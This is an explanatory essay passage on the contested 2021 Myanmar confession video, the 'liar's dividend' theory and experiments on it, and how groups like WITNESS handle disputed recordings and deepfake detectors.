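On 27 April 2022 the court found Suu Kyi guilty and sentenced her to five years in prison, the first verdict in 11 corruption cases against her. A source familiar with the trial told Radio Free Asia that the judge announced the verdict within minutes of opening the session. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch called the charges bogus and the courts "kangaroo courts". Because the hearings were closed and the military controlled the judiciary, the conviction adds little to the existing evidence about the bribe and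 provides none about the video.

Phyo Min Thein fared much better. On 17 February 2023 a township court in Yangon fined him 100,000 kyats, less than $50, according to Eleven Myanmar's *U Phyo Min Thein fined Ks100,000 under Section 130-A of Penal Code* (2023). He reportedly went free after that. The offence concerned the 2020 election, not the gold, and the junta's spokesman said that he had failed to form local election commissions properly. Suu Kyi and the deposed president, Win Myint, had each received three years under the same section of the law. His lighter sentence alone does not prove a deal, because the courts also gave 15 former members of the national election commission the same small fine. The lack of a bribery charge against him is better evidence of a deal.

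On 3 March 2023 the NLD expelled Phyo Min Thein and three other senior members for bolstering "false evidence" against Suu Kyi and for lending the party's name to the junta's planned election, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar opposition expels 4 top officials for allegedly assisting military junta*. By then the party was holding him responsible for what he had said, which it could hardly have done if it still thought the confession was a deepfake.

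Further convictions had brought Suu Kyi's total sentence to 33 years by the end of 2022. It had fallen to 27 years by the spring of 2026, when the authorities reduced it again. NPR's *Myanmar junta says Suu Kyi moved to house arrest, doubts linger* and JURIST's *Former Myanmar leader transitions to house arrest following five year detention* describe the reductions differently, but their figures agree if the authorities cut the sentence by one-sixth twice, on 17 and 30 April. That would have reduced it first to 22 and a half years, then to 18 years and nine months. On 30 April state television also announced that she had moved from prison to house arrest at an undisclosed address. It showed a picture of her smiling beside two officers, which her son, Kim Aris, believed dated from 2022.

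Suu Kyi, aged 81, was still in Naypyitaw that autumn, according to *Myanmar's detained leader Suu Kyi traded health concerns with her son*, an Associated Press report by Macleod Ji (2026). The report described a 20-minute telephone call on 22 October, her first with her son in five years. On 20 November Khaing Khaing Soe, a deputy minister in the president's office, told reporters that Suu Kyi's release depended on her own conduct. The deputy minister listed corruption among the offences that justified the detention, according to DVB (2026), an independent Burmese broadcaster.

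## Was this a case of the liar's dividend?

The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, which they can do because everyone knows convincing fakes exist. The Myanmar video is an awkward example of it, though it is often used as one. The people who called the video fake were not lying, and although the footage was probably genuine, nobody had much reason to believe the statement in it.

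### Chesney and Citron's idea

Two American legal scholars, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Most of the harms they surveyed come from fakes that persuade people of things that never happened, but the liar's dividend comes from denying real events. They described two ways an accused person can do this. One is to produce a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it. The other is to call the genuine recording a deepfake, which requires no software.

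The second method works better as the public learns more about deepfakes, because a viewer who has read several warnings about them may find the denial quite plausible. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

A denial also works only if people are willing to accept it. Chesney and Citron cited research showing that people tend to accept information that pleases them and read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already think. Knowing about deepfakes gives people an excuse to keep believing what they like even when the evidence is genuine. Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian governments to benefit most, because the most prominent opinions prevail when truth becomes a matter of opinion.

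### Who denied what

In the standard case, the person who disowns a recording knows that it is real and stands to lose if others believe it. In Myanmar, the junta released the recording and vouched for it, and the people who rejected it held no power. Nothing suggests that they were lying when they called it a deepfake. They were right to distrust what Phyo Min Thein said, even if they were probably wrong about how the junta had produced the video.

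Suu Kyi had the most to gain from falsely calling the confession a deepfake, but her lawyers did not base her defence on that claim. They attacked the accusation and the witness instead. So it is hard to identify a liar who benefited from the deepfake claim. The junta may have lied, but it gained nothing from the claim.

Chesney and Citron's account of the audience fits much better. The note published by MediaCommons, which regards the case as only a partial match, compares the doubters in Myanmar with supporters of Donald Trump who wanted his "concession" address of January 2021 to be a deepfake. The comparison is a little unfair, because Trump was a free man and Phyo Min Thein was a prisoner. But in both cases people badly wanted a statement not to be real, and because deepfakes were possible, they could believe it wasn't. The deepfake claim also shifted the burden of proof, as the theory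 predicts. Once it had spread, somebody had to show that the footage was real, and hardly anyone in Myanmar had the tools to try.

The note's other example, from Georgia in the autumn of 2021, is closer to the standard case. On the eve of elections, the former president Mikheil Saakashvili released videos announcing his unexpected return to the country. People studied his face and the background for signs of fakery, and senior figures in the ruling party called the videos deepfakes. He was in Georgia, and the police soon arrested him there. A government was dismissing real footage of an opponent whose return might have affected the vote.

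Even so, MediaCommons counts Georgia as a partial match too. One possible reason is that officials may have sincerely thought Saakashvili was abroad, in which case they were wrong but not lying. Any dividend would also have been short-lived, because finding him settled the question. Nobody in Myanmar could directly check whether gold had been given three years earlier.

### Did the junta use the same argument?

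The day after the broadcast, Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Coconuts that people should be sceptical of a video that could so obviously have been faked or coerced. But he warned that assuming everything is fake "plays into the hands of people with real coercive, physical power". He expected such people to start dismissing citizens' videos of their abuses, and videos of officers admitting war crimes, as fake too. This would have been the usual form of the liar's dividend, with the junta exploiting the protesters' scepticism to deny real evidence.

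There is little sign of a liar's dividend here. The junta denied killing protesters, but the denials Frontier Myanmar documented in early March took another form. Eyewitnesses said security forces shot Ma Kyal Sin, 19, in the head at a protest in Mandalay on 3 March. State newspapers disclaimed responsibility and cited unnamed "experts" on her injury. A TikTok video went further and claimed that someone standing behind her at the protest had been coordinating with snipers from a third party. In that account, the scene at the protest was real and the dispute was over who fired.

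These denials came more than two weeks before the confession, so they can't show what the junta learned from the reaction to it. The reporting on the case records no later occasion when the junta called a protester's video a deepfake. It may have done so without anyone reporting it, and dismissing unwelcome evidence was not new in Myanmar. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) lists Myanmar among the places where politicians had used the cry of "fake news", citing a 2017 article. That article appeared more than three years before the coup and concerned news coverage in general. On present evidence, Gregory's warning remains a reasonable fear about what the junta might do.

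### Does crying fake work?

Schiff and colleagues, who are political scientists, also ran the first experiments on whether politicians gain from false claims of this kind. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies. Each person saw a real story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. Of these participants, 11,820 read the story and 3,467 watched it on video. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active so that the study would not affect anyone's vote.

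The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four of the studies, he either stayed silent or claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of this claim played on uncertainty by suggesting that it is hard to know what is true any more, while the other blamed political opponents and rallied supporters against them. Participants then rated how willing they were to support the politician, defend him, vote for him or give him money.

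Against written stories, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first study, about 44 per cent of readers said they would not support the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when he called the story fake.

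The claims mostly failed against video. Neither version helped in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the study in November 2022, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues could not determine why. More people had heard of deepfakes by then (the share who hadn't heard of them fell from 22 to 8 per cent), and American elections had just taken place, which may have strengthened party loyalties. The comparison between text and video is also slightly uneven, because a politician who calls a video a deepfake is alleging that somebody went to the trouble of making one, which is a bigger claim than saying that a written story is false.

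It is less clear that falsely calling a story fake helps a politician much more than an ordinary lie. In the remaining study, which used only text, a claim of misinformation earned more support than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations. Its advantage over a plain denial was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiments also don't settle whether people believed the politicians. The earlier studies found no clear effect on belief. In the last one, participants answered a more direct question about whether the politician "really said" the words. When he stayed silent, 44 per cent agreed that he had, compared with about 35 per cent when he called the story fake.

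These findings don't transfer easily to Myanmar. The experiments test whether an accused politician's denial persuades an audience, but in Myanmar the audience came up with the denial itself. Schiff and colleagues also cropped the news banners out of their clips so that people would react to the politician rather than the broadcaster. That made sense for the experiment, but it removed the information that mattered most in Myanmar, which was who had released the video. The weak results for video therefore don't show that people who already distrust the source will believe what they see.

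The experiments are more useful for judging Gregory's warning. If the junta had called a protester's video a deepfake in 2021, the American results suggest that it would have persuaded few people who did not already support it. That may not hold for long, because the experiments ended before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) wrote that doubt was becoming the default and that the mislabelling of authentic material as AI-generated was growing faster than its manipulation. They drew on cases from WITNESS, where both work, and did not measure the trend, but they see far more disputed footage than most people.

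### Who should have the detectors?

WITNESS's lesson from Myanmar was about the false positive and the people who trusted it. That July, Gregory wrote on its blog that open detectors without support or explanation "are more dangerous than useful". Most journalists lacked the training to correct the people who had run the scans.

He wanted funders, journalism schools and social media platforms to pay for that training. He also proposed a standing group of forensic experts who could take on important cases quickly, including those where someone was dismissing real footage. He thought a corruption allegation against a leading politician was the kind of case they should handle. Companies that build video-generation tools would also have to share technical information that makes their output easier to detect.

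If detectors are widely available, a forger can use one to test and adjust a fake until it passes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies and civil society groups, called this the Deepfake Detection Dilemma: journalists and activists need access that only platforms and researchers have, but wide access may make the tools less effective. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist whom Chesney and Citron quote, had already predicted that determined forgers would build ways of defeating detection into their fakes. Gregory largely agreed. In an interview with the Carnegie Council in early 2024, he said that detectors available to everyone "get broken so quickly", and argued for giving them to the journalists, election officials and human rights defenders who need them most.

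WITNESS and the Partnership on AI had put the dilemma to some of those people in early 2021, in focus groups of 12 to 15. The participants came from earlier WITNESS meetings for Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa and included journalists, fact-checkers and community activists. Many leaned towards controlled access, with a trusted organisation running the detector for others, but they also wanted some tools to stay open to all. Controlled access could shut out the poorest and most vulnerable groups, and it depends on an intermediary that people trust. In some countries the biggest media companies have ties to the government or to business, so an outsider who picked one as the gatekeeper could do real harm.

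They proposed both kinds of access, with training for everyone who uses either. This doesn't remove the forger's advantage, though it could limit the damage if fewer people can use the best detectors. The dilemma concerns forgers who learn to beat a detector, but the Myanmar case suggests that it leaves out another problem, because honest users there trusted a detector that was probably wrong. Keeping the detector from the public would have prevented the misleading score, but it would have given viewers no better way to check the junta's video, and those who didn't recognise the voice would still have doubted it.

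### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS later built something close to the expert group Gregory had asked for. Since 2023, its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has taken disputed recordings from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders and passed them to media forensics specialists, who run several detection tools and interpret the results. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* advises people to try simpler checks first, such as tracing the source and comparing the material with other evidence. The Force is for cases those checks can't resolve.

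In its first three years or so, the Force worked on elections in countries including Ghana, India, Bolivia and the Philippines, according to WITNESS's (2026) submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. WITNESS reported in May 2026 that about a third of the cases the Force analysed were authentic recordings wrongly labelled as AI-generated. In early 2024 Gregory had put the share at "maybe the majority". That was a loose estimate, and fakes have become much more common since, so the lower figure doesn't mean that false accusations have become rarer.

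Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) reports three audio cases that Gregory described in July 2025, with different outcomes. In the first, a politician dismissed real recordings of himself as AI, a textbook attempt at the liar's dividend. In the second, a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible and encouraging lying to them also turned out to be genuine. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was real. This third recording is very close to the evidence Gregory had worried about in 2021, because an inconclusive result is enough for an officer who wants to deny it.

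Inconclusive results are common. In its 2025 guide to evaluating detectors, WITNESS reported that some of the most advanced tools had failed to give a reliable answer in 36 per cent of cases, because of compression or because their training data did not resemble the material. Wojciak and anlen give the example of a low-resolution video that seemed to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. The Force's tools gave no conclusive result. They might well have failed on copies of the Myanmar confession too. WITNESS runs the Force, so its figures are better evidence of the difficulties the Force meets than of how often its experts are right.

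Demand for this work is growing. In September 2026 WITNESS started its first regional version of the Force, in Brazil, ahead of the October elections. Brazilian fact-checkers had already found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates. The same month, WITNESS announced on its *Reality Check* page a report on the floods that killed more than 1,380 people in Nepal that August. Fact-checkers there had to deal with AI-generated videos, old footage from other disasters, and genuine flood footage that people had mistaken for AI.

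In a 2025 case from Georgia, the Force caught the kind of error that had misled people in Myanmar. A video was presented as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters, and a detector flagged it as AI. The Force's experts traced the result to blurred sections and a red circle that an editor had added to highlight part of the picture. As in Myanmar, the false positive favoured people in conflict with the authorities, since the protesters could have used it to have the evidence thrown out. The experts' correction did not address whether the charges were fair.

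Another Georgian case from that year was even more like Phyo Min Thein's. In a leaked phone call, a senior cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, appeared to withdraw his support for the protests. Fact-checkers asked the Force whether AI had generated the voice and whether it was really his, since a detector that finds no trace of AI can't rule out an impersonator. To answer the second question, the experts compare the voice with authentic recordings of the speaker. Wojciak and anlen note that such recordings can be hard to find for lesser-known people, but Phyo Min Thein had given speeches and press conferences as chief minister.
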